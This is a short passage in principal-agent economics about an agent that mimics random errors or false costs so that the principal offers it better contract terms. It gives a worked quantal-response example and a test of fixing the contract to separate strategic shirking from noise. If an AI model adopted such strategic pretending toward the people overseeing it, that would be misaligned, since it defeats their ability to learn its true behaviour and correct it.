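An agent can deceive the principal by imitating random errors as well as by imitating preferences. At a payment of 3, a quantal agent with λ = 1 and a cost of 2 works about 60% of the time. An agent with a cost of 1 can produce the same record by shirking more often than it would through error alone. One way to tell them apart is to fix the contract for all remaining rounds. An agent that was shirking to get better terms then has no reason to continue, while an agent that errs at random will go on erring. But the principal can then no longer use what it learns to improve that agent's contract, and if the agent suspects that the principal will change the contract anyway, it may keep pretending.
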